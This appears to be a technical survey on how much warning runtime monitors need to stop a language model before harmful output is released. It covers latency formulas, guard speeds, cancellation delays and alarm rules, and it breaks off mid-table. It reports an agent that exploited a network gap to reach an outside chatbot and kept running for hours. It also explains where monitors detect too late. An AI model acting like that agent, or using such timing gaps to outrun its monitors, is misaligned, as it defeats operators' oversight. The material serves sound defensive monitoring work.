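# How many tokens of warning a runtime monitor needs to interrupt a language model before it commits to an answer

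## Tokens, monitors and the points after which output cannot be recalled

A runtime monitor is a program that scores a language model's output or internal state during generation and can intervene by cutting the response off, steering it, or making the model start again. Commercial services already run such monitors, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documents one. When a classifier detects a policy violation in a response that is already streaming to the customer, the response ends and is marked as a refusal, but the text from before the stop stays in the message. That text is a harmless "Hello.." in Anthropic's sample, but the mechanism does not guarantee that it will be harmless.

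A monitor's value depends on its timing as well as its accuracy. A correct verdict is too late if the reader has already seen the harmful sentence or the command has already run. The warning needed for an interruption is easiest to count in tokens, because a language model produces its output one token at a time.

### Generation and streaming

A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce one, the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one: the most probable token under greedy decoding, a weighted random draw under sampling. The new token joins the text, and the computation runs again on a text that is now one token longer. The probability of a whole response y₁ … y_T to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

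p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that works at the same pace. At each step it receives the prompt, the earlier tokens and the new token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). It must decide before the rest of the sentence has been generated. In the paper's example, such a guard may block the phrase "how to overdose" at the last word even if the passage is about preventing overdoses.

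Generating a token and sending it to a user are separate steps. By default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, the company's servers generate the entire output before sending any of it. With streaming switched on, they send each piece while the model generates the next. OpenAI's sample stream arrives in twelve pieces of roughly a word each. OpenAI also warns that partial text is harder to moderate. Its own moderation scores arrive only once the full output is available, so a customer who streams and relies on those scores is checking text that users have already read.

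### What a monitor can read

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) groups monitors by the signal they use. The crudest signal is the length of the response so far. The next is the emitted text, the only signal an outsider always has. A monitor can search the text for forbidden patterns or repeated phrases, or pass it to a guard model, a second model that judges whether text is safe.

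A monitor can also use token probabilities. The more widely the model spreads its probability over candidate tokens, the less certain it is at that point. The monitor can average this spread over the last few dozen or few hundred tokens and watch for a change.

The deepest signal is the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to the next token. A probe is a small classifier that someone has trained on these numbers. In its usual linear form it multiplies the activation h_t at token t by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

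s_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

The generator already computes h_t, so the probe adds almost no work. Activations may also contain signs of upcoming text before the model outputs any of it, which is why so much of the research on early warning uses probes. Only whoever runs the model can read the activations.

### Settled, written, released

"Committing to an answer" can mean any of three events: the answer becomes settled inside the model; the answer appears in the text; or the text reaches a user or an action that depends on it executes.

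In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, its parity, and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". For 3, 4, 5 and 6, the lines would give 7, 11, 18, even, yes. Across 96 responses, the verdict appeared at token 43 on average.

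To find out when the answer was settled, Zhang and colleagues went back to every token before the verdict and computed how probable the model made each of the two possible endings at that point. The difference of the two log-probabilities is a running score:

δ_t = S(yes) − S(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability that the two endings share. The answer counts as settled at the first token where δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which the favoured ending never changes. On average, this happened at about token 26, 17 tokens before the model wrote the verdict at token 43. The delivery system determines when the verdict is released. A service that streams token by token releases it immediately, while one that checks whole responses releases it only after the check. If a payment program acts on the word "yes", the monitor has to intervene before the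 payment is made.

The average of 17 tokens depends on the setup. The median was 10, so a minority of answers that settled early pulled the average up, and in a stricter rerun with tightly controlled formatting the average fell to 3.5. The gap can be far wider in long written reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer typically settles in one sharp step, on average closer to the middle of the reasoning than to its end.

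Actions follow the same sequence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that could predict from a model's activations whether the model would call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. The model still has to write the call, and other software has to run it, so a monitor could interrupt at any point before the call is executed.

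A monitor cannot be sure that a model has settled on an answer, because nobody knows until the response is over whether the favourite will change again. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the model would give the correct answer if asked now and whether the answer stays correct at every later checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that stopped as soon as δ had reached 2 and the same answer had been the favourite for the last three tokens. It fired almost at the first token, and the answer it picked matched the eventual verdict in 52% of the parity responses, which is about chance. Rules that they calibrated on sample responses did much better, but with much shorter leads. A settled answer can also be wrong. On a harder comparison task, the model settled on eight wrong answers,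 on average 19 tokens before it wrote them.

A probe that seems to read a model's answer may also be detecting mostly the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes on puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion first named its answer, the probe identified that answer 18% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Just before the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe for that candidate was 97% accurate, while a probe for the final answer was 22% accurate. The readable signal in these puzzles was therefore mostly the next word, and a monitor built on it would get a few tokens' notice at best. With a different model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next mention,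 but the task and the probe had changed too, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

Of the three events, only release is irreversible. A model can drop an answer it has settled on, and a server can delete text it has written but not sent. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) therefore gives an output guard two duties: to decide whether text breaks the rules, and to intervene before that text reaches the user. A guard that recognises a forbidden pattern after its last piece has been sent has detected the violation too late to keep it from the user.

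Some services still try to remove text they have already displayed. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes an evening in November 2026 when the lab asked the Chinese model DeepSeek whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek's visible reasoning began to summarise reports of closed accounts, but then a one-line refusal replaced all of it. The lab had saved the text a few seconds after asking and later published an account of it. This was a single test by a small outlet, but one case is enough to show that users can keep text that a service later removes from the screen.

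### Measuring the timing of an alarm

Suppose a model streams a 40-token reply about a medicine. The first 24 tokens are correct, but tokens 25 to 40 state a dangerous dose. In the line below, dots stand for the correct tokens, crosses for the dangerous ones, and A and B for the alarms of two monitors.

```
token    1        10        20        30        40
text     ........................xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
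alarms                   A            B
```

The onset is the position of the first failing token, here 25. The alarm occurs when a monitor's decision rule is first satisfied, in the simplest case at the first token whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Monitor A fires at token 17, so it has a lead of 25 − 17 = 8 tokens. Monitor B fires at token 30, so it has no lead but a detection delay of 30 − 25 = 5 tokens. Lead is positive here when the alarm comes first, but De Negri and colleagues subtract the onset from the alarm, so a warning 100 tokens ahead appears as −100 in their tables.

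Exposure is the number of failing tokens that reach the user before the stop takes effect. If two more tokens reach the user after any alarm, monitor B's user sees failing tokens 25 to 32, an exposure of 8. With monitor A, the last token to reach the user is number 19, so the exposure is zero.

The closest published precedent for this measure concerns video. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, studied a generator that shows each chunk of a clip as soon as it is ready, and they add up the harmful frames h_t in every chunk from the onset ν to the last chunk before the guard stops the stream at τ:

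E = h_ν + h_ν₊₁ + … + h_τ₋₁

The generator showed an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 without a guard, and 0.91 with a video model checking every chunk. Exposure in this setting is zero even if the guard acts exactly at the onset, because it can stop a chunk before anyone sees it. If a text monitor scores tokens only after they are sent and fires at token 25, it is too late to withhold that token.

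All of these numbers depend on where someone places the onset. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses for *NExT-Guard* (2026), a monitor for harmful text, and the paper takes the first marked token as the onset. De Negri and colleagues had a language model locate the start of repetition loops, then checked the results by hand. Depending on the generator, the reviewers kept the model's onset in 74% to 92% of the loops they confirmed. The convention for choosing the onset matters as much as errors in locating it. If the parity model gets the total wrong on the third line and the verdict wrong on the fifth, the failure can begin at either place. Moving the onset from the third line to the fifth adds the tokens in between to every monitor's lead without improving any monitor.

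### Classifying, detecting, warning

De Negri and colleagues built their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, around three monitoring tasks. In response classification, the monitor judges the completed response. In failure detection, it fires after the failure has started. In early warning, it fires before the first failing token.

Researchers usually grade classification by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing response a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. If two failing responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failing response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

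That calculation does not take time into account. Ranking responses requires one score for each, so when a monitor scores every token, De Negri and colleagues use the highest token score, wherever in the response it falls. On repetition loops, a rule that flags only the last token of any response that has hit the length limit reaches an AUROC above 0.998 on all three models they tested, although it can never give any warning. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that a monitor can tell bad responses from good ones, but not that it can do so in time.

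On the forty-token line, a classifier that waits for token 40 leaves all 16 failing tokens with the user. Detection limits the damage, but it cannot bring it to zero if the system withholds nothing: the failure has to be under way before there is anything to detect, and by then at least one failing token has gone out. Only a warning leaves room to prevent every one of them. (A buffer, which holds tokens back until a check is complete, changes this, because a late alarm can then still come before the release.)

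A monitor that fires at token 24, one token before the model commits to an answer, is too late if the system lets two more tokens through before it stops, because the user still sees tokens 25 and 26.

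## How many tokens it takes to stop a model

These examples assume that the model generates two tokens after the alarm. In a running system, the number depends on how fast the model generates tokens and how long the stop takes. It can range from zero to well over a thousand.

### From milliseconds to tokens

Let g be the time the model takes per token. Let d be the time from the moment a token is available for scoring until a stop triggered by that token takes effect. The model goes on writing during d. If g is 10 ms and d is 35 ms, three more tokens appear, after 10, 20 and 30 ms. The fourth was due at 40 ms and never comes. In general the model adds

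k = max(0, ⌈d/g⌉ − 1)

tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

If the service sends out every token at once and the alarm falls on token a, the last token the user sees is a + k. The onset has to lie beyond that token, so the alarm must come at least k + 1 tokens before the onset. A buffer relaxes the condition. If the server always holds back the newest B tokens and discards them when it stops, the last visible token is a + k − B, and the condition becomes

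lead ≥ k − B + 1

When the right-hand side is negative, the alarm can come that many tokens after the onset of the failure without the user seeing any of it. The table shows the formula's results for a 200 ms delay.

| Time per token (g) | Tokens added (k) | Tokens withheld (B) | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 ms | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 ms | 19 | 30 | −10 |
| 20 ms | 9 | 0 | 10 |
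| 100 ms | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the model takes 10 ms per token and there is no buffer, the monitor needs 20 tokens of warning. If a buffer withholds 20 tokens, the alarm can come at the onset, and if it withholds 30, the alarm can come 10 tokens after it. If the model takes 100 ms per token, the same monitor on the same network needs only 2 tokens of warning without a buffer.

Whether a lead of a given number of tokens is long enough therefore depends on how fast the model generates them. The parity test's average of 17 tokens between settling and verdict would be three too few at 10 ms per token and 15 more than needed at 100 ms.

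The formula also gives the number of failing tokens the user sees when the warning is too short, which is k − B + 1 − lead unless the response ends first. For monitor B in the medicine example, with a lead of −5, k = 2 and no buffer, this gives 8 tokens, the same as the count by hand.

Average times are a poor basis for this calculation. If most stops take 200 ms but one in twenty takes 600 ms, a lead of 20 tokens is too short for the slow stops, which need 60. An operator who wants to cover nearly every stop has to use a slow d and a fast g in the formula.

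### What fills the delay

The delay starts with the wait for the next check. A guard that runs after every token has no such wait. If it runs every 50 tokens, it does not check the first token of a block until the model has generated the other 49. At 10 ms per token, that adds up to 490 ms to the other 200 ms of delay and raises the required lead from 20 tokens to 69. A slower generator does not reduce the number of tokens added. At 100 ms per token, the lead rises from 2 tokens to 51.

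The next step is scoring, which takes almost no time with a linear probe and a few milliseconds with a small guard model. A large model hosted by another company takes far longer, because the text has to travel to it and the answer has to come back. *Held While Waiting* (2026), a study of the resources that AI agents tie up while they wait for a model, reports that each additional output token in such calls added 19.3 to 19.5 ms, a little over 50 tokens per second, and that every call also had a fixed delay of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. If the generator and the judge both ran at these speeds, the generator would write another 46 to 61 tokens before the judge's answer began. In a separate set of 50 calls, to a different model from a different place, the fixed delay was about 3.5 seconds, enough for the generator to write about 180 tokens. The length of the input made no measurable difference to the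 wait, so sending the judge a shorter extract would probably not have helped.

Network delays between the generator, guard and user add to the time it takes to stop a model, and so does the cancellation. Published measurements usually cover only one of these parts, so whoever runs the system has to add them up.

### How fast a guard can score

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed the scoring step for StreamGuard, their family of guard models for streamed text. They divide r, the guard's average time per decision, by ḡ, the generator's average time per token, and call the result the decision ratio:

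ρ = r / ḡ

They estimate that max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1) tokens still go out after a decision to block, which is the formula for k when scoring is the only delay.

The generators were two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3. The one with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 ms per token, and the one with 70 billion took 99.2 ms. All models ran on Nvidia H100 chips, the larger generator on two and each of the others on one. The times are averages over 100 runs per model, with each run timed over the 1,024 tokens that followed a 1,024-token text. The last column below is the smaller generator's 9.8 ms minus the guard's time.

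| Guard | Time per decision | Ratio to 8B generator | Ratio to 70B generator | Time to spare, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 | 7.4 ms |
| Llama3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 | 6.6 ms |
| Gemma3, 1B | 3.7 ms | 0.375 | 0.037 | 6.1 ms |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 4.3 ms | 0.439 | 0.043 | 5.5 ms |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4.9 ms | 0.501 | 0.050 | 4.9 ms |
| Llama3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 | 3.8 ms |
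| Llama3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 | 0.3 ms |

Every ratio is below 1, so the formula adds no extra tokens for any of the 14 pairings. The user has already received the token that set off the alarm, so the required lead is one token. If the server held each token until its score was ready, no lead would be needed.

The largest guard barely keeps up with the smaller generator, as expected, since both are 8-billion-parameter Llama networks that make one pass per token. With only 0.3 ms to spare, almost any additional delay lets out another token. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured a delay of about 3 ms from a proxy server that ran on the same machine as the model and passed its output on. Adding 3 ms raises d from 9.5 to 12.5 ms and the required lead from one token to two. The same delay would not change the required lead for the 70-billion-parameter generator.

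The StreamGuard figures leave out network delay, the time needed to cancel a response, and the load from many users sharing one chip. They are also averages, and generators do not always deliver tokens at an even pace. Kavumba and colleagues used a simple software setup and expect specialised serving software to make both generators and guards faster. The ratio of guard time to generator time would stay the same only if both sped up by the same factor. If the generator became twice as fast and the largest guard stayed at 9.5 ms, the ratio would be 1.94 and one more token would get out.

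### When the guard is slower than the generator

When the ratio is above 1, the formula for extra tokens depends on how the guard handles the tokens that pile up while it is busy. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that their guard takes about 22 ms per step on one H100. Paired with a generator that takes 9.8 ms per token, this guard would have a ratio of 22.2 / 9.8 ≈ 2.27, and Kavumba and colleagues' formula gives two extra tokens.

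That is right for the first token of a response. If the guard scores tokens strictly one at a time, however, it falls further behind with every token. When the generator has written n tokens, the guard has scored only about n/ρ of them, so its lag is

n − n/ρ = n(1 − 1/ρ)

At a ratio of 2.27, the guard is about 56 tokens behind after 100 tokens and about 559 behind after 1,000. An alarm is delayed by more than these figures suggest, because the generator keeps writing while the guard works through the backlog. By the time the guard has scored token 100, the generator has reached token 227. The delay d grows with the position of the failure, so no single value describes the system. In a 400-token response, the verdict on any failure after token 176 arrives once the response is already complete, too late for the monitor to interrupt it.

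A guard can avoid this by scoring all waiting tokens in a single pass. The generator has to produce its tokens one at a time, but the guard's input already exists, so the guard can process several tokens in parallel, as a model does when it reads a prompt. Suppose a pass over two or three tokens takes about as long as a pass over one. A token that arrives just as a pass begins gets its score after one pass, or 22.2 ms. A token that narrowly misses the start waits almost two passes, or just under 44.4 ms. The generator emits two to four more tokens in that time, so the required lead stays between three and five tokens however long the response is.

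The assumption about how long a pass takes is plausible for this guard. Lenin and colleagues found that fixed overhead takes up most of the step when the guard serves one response, and that scoring 64 responses together takes only 6.7% longer than scoring one. However, they tested separate responses, not several waiting tokens of the same response.

The operator can also hold each token until the guard has scored it, so the guard's lag slows the output but doesn't let unscored tokens reach the user. The user then receives a token every 22.2 ms instead of every 9.8 ms, or about 45 tokens per second instead of 102.

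### Cancelling a response

The value of d depends on which part of the system stops the text after the alarm. The engine that runs the model can abort the response, or a program between the engine and the user can stop passing tokens on. In the second case, the engine may keep generating tokens for a while, but nobody sees them.

Zhang and Wang measured aborts in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one H100. They overloaded the engine so that clients gave up waiting and disconnected, then traced what happened to the abandoned requests. In all six traced runs with cancellation switched on, every recorded abort came less than half a second after the client disconnected. At 20 ms per token, half a second is 25 tokens, so a monitor would have needed at most that much lead in these runs. An abort is probably faster on a quiet server, because a single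 engine step in this test could include thousands of prompt tokens from other requests.

An abort also cannot stop work that the engine has already sent to the chip. In the version that Zhang and Wang tested, up to two steps per response could be under way, and these always ran to the end. If the model is writing one token per step, these steps produce at most two tokens.

Text already on its way to the user can be a larger problem. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at Nvidia aborted responses in an older version of vLLM and counted the tokens that still arrived. Over 18 trials, 170 tokens arrived after the abort, about nine per trial, because they were waiting in queues inside the server. The team then added a check at delivery that rejects any token from a response that is no longer valid, and the number fell to zero.

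A queue of nine tokens counts as a buffer of nine, the B in the formula, only if the stop discards those tokens and the server doesn't deliver them afterward. A check at delivery makes the queue a usable buffer and lowers the required lead by the queue's length, but an operator cannot rely on this because the queue may be empty at the next alarm.

Repeated interruptions make ordinary aborts much less reliable. The Nvidia team took a month of records from a coding agent and replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, which had 24 interruptions across three tasks. With vLLM's own abort, up to 22 obsolete responses were running at the same time, and 40,499 obsolete tokens reached the recipients, nearly 1,700 per interruption. No obsolete tokens reached them with the team's redesigned system, which includes the delivery check. The additional checks slowed normal token generation by a median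 of about 1%. The prompts in the replay were artificial, so the token counts may not carry over to real coding sessions, but an abort time measured on a single response is a poor guide to how a server will handle a burst of interruptions.

Some aborts take seconds, even though the model writes no tokens in that time. This can happen while the model is still reading a long prompt, because the engine may have to finish the current block before it can stop. In the Nvidia tests, this took 0.7 seconds for a block of about 4,000 prompt tokens and 3.9 seconds for one of about 16,000. The user sees no harmful text during the delay, but the replacement response starts later.

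### Stopping a whole job

All these delays concern a single response. An operator may also need to stop a job that runs many copies of a model at once, which takes longer. OpenAI has a central switch for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and output also stops if the switch fails.

A model writing 50 tokens per second produces 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, more than many complete answers contain. The switch limits how long a misbehaving job can continue. It is not meant to stop one bad sentence, and no monitor can be expected to give that much warning of one. The total grows with the size of the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report summarising OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (published 18 November 2026), mentions a mathematics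 project with 10,000 agents. If all of them wrote at 50 tokens per second, they would add 17.5 million tokens in 35 seconds.

According to 日本時事新聞, the servers that run the models check whether a job still has permission to produce output, and they store the answer for a short time. The model can continue until that stored permission expires, so the 35-second delay has little to do with computing speed. OpenAI is working on reducing the delay to zero. Because the servers enforce the stop, it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

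The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the model. The time before that decision can be much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments exploited a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A model writing continuously at 50 tokens per second would produce 450,000 tokens in that time, and the 35 seconds would account for less than half a percent of them.

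## How a running score becomes an alarm

A monitor only gives each token a score, so a decision rule has to determine from these scores whether to stop the model. A strict rule wrongly interrupts fewer responses, but it usually fires later, which leaves fewer tokens of warning.

### One high score or several in a row

The simplest rule interrupts the model as soon as the score crosses a fixed threshold. This adds no tokens to the delay, but a single stray high score can cut off a good response.

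Some guards wait for several flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model for streamed text that flags a response only after judging two successive tokens unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues adopted the same rule for StreamGuard. A rule that needs m flags in a row fires m − 1 tokens after the first flag. To leave 20 tokens of warning, the first flag must come 21 tokens before the model commits to an answer under a two-flag rule, and 35 tokens before under a sixteen-flag rule.

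Requiring several flags in a row filters out isolated high scores, so the operator can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. A lower threshold may bring the first flag forward, but not always by enough to make up for the wait for the remaining flags. When De Negri and colleagues required 16 or 64 flags in a row and readjusted the threshold, the alarms came no earlier.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with ToRA, a monitor that fires on a single high score, on 813 unsafe responses. With false alarms limited to 5%, the median delay after the onset was 5 tokens for ToRA and 7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Tightening the limit to 1% raised the delays to 8.3 and 17 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream's wait for a second flag may explain part of the difference between the monitors, since it adds one token if the score stays high and more if the score hovers around the threshold.

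### Adding up the evidence

A failure may also show up as many slightly raised scores, none of them high enough to trigger an alarm. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from industrial quality control, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_t₋₁ + x_t − k), starting from S₀ = 0

Here x_t is the score of token t, and k is a reference value between the typical healthy score and the typical failing one. Healthy tokens mostly lower the running sum S_t, and failing tokens mostly raise it. The alarm triggers when S_t reaches a threshold h. Without the reset at zero, a long healthy stretch would drive the sum far below zero, and a later failure would have to bring it all the way back up before triggering the alarm.

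Suppose healthy tokens score 0.3 on average and failing tokens score 0.7, so k = 0.5, and let h = 0.6. In the run below, the failure begins at token 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x_t | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| x_t − k | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Sum S_t | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

CUSUM fires at token 7, two tokens after the onset. A fixed threshold of 0.9 or below fires by token 2, while the text is still healthy, and a higher one never fires. A two-flag rule either fires by token 3 or does not fire through token 7.

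The delay is roughly the threshold h divided by the average amount a failing token adds to the sum, here 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 tokens. Itkin (2026) shows in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* that, for independent scores and high thresholds, doubling h doubles the delay but squares the average number of healthy tokens between false alarms, for example from 100 to 10,000.

Itkin also measured the benefit on a detector of false statements, using the log-odds of a classifier's output as x_t. With one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens, a fixed threshold caught false statements on average 17.9 tokens after they began, and CUSUM on the same scores caught them after 13.4. These averages leave out the statements that the detector missed. Replacing a simple linear classifier with a better one saved 12.9 tokens, so the quality of the score mattered more than the alarm rule.

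### Errors per token and errors per response

One false alarm per 100 healthy tokens may sound strict, but a response contains many tokens and each of them is a chance to go wrong. If every healthy token has a probability p of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, the share of healthy n-token responses with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 120, about the average length in Itkin's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy response is 70%. To interrupt only 1% of healthy responses, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 12,000 tokens. Itkin counts errors per token because the theory of detection delay uses that unit. At the setting that gives the 13.4-token delay, the monitor averages more than one false alarm per 120 healthy tokens, which is too many for most services that would stop a response at the first alarm.

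The 70% figure assumes that token scores are independent, but in Itkin's tests, one detector's scores on consecutive tokens had a correlation of 0.94, and a score took about 22 tokens to become roughly independent of its earlier value. False flags therefore come in clusters. At a false-flag rate of 1% per token, a healthy 120-token response still contains 1.2 flagged tokens on average, but fewer responses contain any. If five out of six flagged tokens are followed immediately by another, the average cluster is six tokens long. There are then 0.2 clusters per response on average, and about 18% of healthy responses contain at least one.

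Clustering also makes the consecutive-flag rule less useful. With independent errors, requiring two flags in a row would cut the share of interrupted healthy responses from 70% to about 1%. With errors in clusters of six, it would cut the share only from 18% to about 15%, because most false flags are next to another false flag.

An operator who doesn't know how the errors depend on each other can only estimate a wide range for the false alarm rate per response. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits. If each of n tokens has a probability p of being falsely flagged, the rate per response lies between p, when the false flags always occur together, and n·p, capped at 100%, when they never do. For p = 1% and 120 tokens, the range is 1% to 100%. The same problem arises when an agent makes several decisions in one task. If the decisions are independent, a 5% error rate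 per decision becomes 40% per task with ten decisions and 64% with twenty.

The operator therefore has to set the false-alarm budget for whole responses or tasks. Even then, if one response in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 5% budget may stop about 50 healthy responses for each harmful one.

### Setting the threshold from healthy responses

The direct way to limit false alarms is to collect healthy responses, record the most suspicious score in each, and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of those scores crosses. Dependence between tokens doesn't matter here, because each response counts once.

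Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with conformal risk control, which corrects for the limited number of calibration responses. Their score measures safety, so the monitor fires when it falls below a threshold λ. Let R̂(λ) be the share of n healthy calibration responses in which this happens at least once, and let ε be the false-alarm budget. The threshold is

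λ̂ = max { λ : n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε }

The alarm threshold is the most sensitive one that keeps the false-alarm rate within budget after adding one imaginary healthy response that always causes a false alarm. With 99 calibration responses and a budget of 5%, at most four of them may trigger an alarm. With fewer than 19, the imaginary response alone exceeds the budget, so no threshold qualifies.

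The resulting guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 calibration responses, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of those sets.

Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version. It replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound U, which the true rate exceeds with a probability of at most δ:

λ̂ = max { λ : U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε }

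The budget now holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of possible calibration sets. For δ = 5%, an exact binomial bound allows only one false alarm among the 99 responses instead of four, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 responses to 59. (Schirmer and colleagues use a somewhat more cautious bound.) The stricter limit on false alarms also makes the monitor miss more failures.

An operator who worries more about missed failures than false alarms can calibrate on failing responses instead and limit the share that the monitor misses. This doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which was high in the tests whenever the permitted share of misses was low.

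This calibration is necessary even when a verifier outputs accurate probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a verifier correctly assigns 99% of an agent's runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance would stop about half of all successful runs, because that many belong to the larger group, even though the threshold might seem to put only 1% of them at risk.

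### A single threshold against a sequential test

A single threshold uses only the worst score so far. Sadhuka and colleagues' method, e-valuator, uses the whole sequence of scores. After each step, it compares how probable the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

M_t = p(s₁ … s_t | failure) / p(s₁ … s_t | success)

If these probabilities were known exactly, an alarm at M_t ≥ 1/α would stop at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long they lasted. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. In practice, e-valuator has to estimate the ratio with a separate small classifier for each step, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. A second version therefore sets the threshold using the highest M_t from each successful calibration run.

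Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of e-valuator with their own two monitors, giving all four the same scores and calibration data. The first test used step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each step. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits except the 1/α version of e-valuator, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% for Mistral. That version also had the highest power (the share of failing responses that a monitor flags) when the limit was low. The strict single threshold and the recalibrated e-valuator had about the same power. The single thresholds fired about halfway through the solutions they flagged, and e-valuator fired much later.

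Two further tests concerned harmful text. The first used FineHarm, a set of single responses, scored by a small model already trained on that dataset to judge harm token by token. The single thresholds had the highest power, close to 100%. The second used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, scored each turn. Power stayed below 80% for every monitor and was highest for the recalibrated e-valuator. On both datasets, all four monitors stayed within the false-alarm budget, and the single thresholds again fired earlier.

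Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite order. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a budget of 40%, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs, while a calibrated single threshold caught 36%. On MATH, with a budget of 30%, e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, and every alternative took at least 6.8. The two papers used different verifiers and mostly different models, which may account for much of the disagreement. They also measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only failures that are obvious early looks fast. Their results therefore don't show that a single threshold would catch the same failure sooner.

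These tests also don't show how many tokens of warning an operator would get. They measure delay as the fraction of the response that the model had completed at the alarm, and an alarm halfway through a solution may come before or after the first mistake.

The source of the score mattered more than the rule. Schirmer and colleagues repeated the Mistral test, replacing the external verifier's scores with the lowest token probability the generator assigned in each step. With the allowed false-alarm rate near 30%, the share of failures caught by each of the four monitors fell from above 90% to about 50%. Stopping 30% of responses at random would catch 30% of the failures, so the token probabilities were only modestly informative. They take almost no computation, while the external verifier needs a pass through a second model at every step, which adds to the stopping delay.

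### A good ranking can still give a poor alarm

Developers often choose monitors by AUROC, the probability that a failing response scores higher than a healthy one. Suppose every failing response scores higher than 90% of the healthy ones but lower than the other 10%. The AUROC is then 0.90. But if at most 5% of healthy responses may trigger an alarm, the threshold has to lie among those top healthy scores, which are above every failing score, so the monitor detects none of the failures.

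Gao found less extreme versions of this when testing probes on four tasks. The thresholds were set on separate calibration data to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within the budget. The first two monitors in the table combine activations with text features, and the other two use only activations.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
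|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
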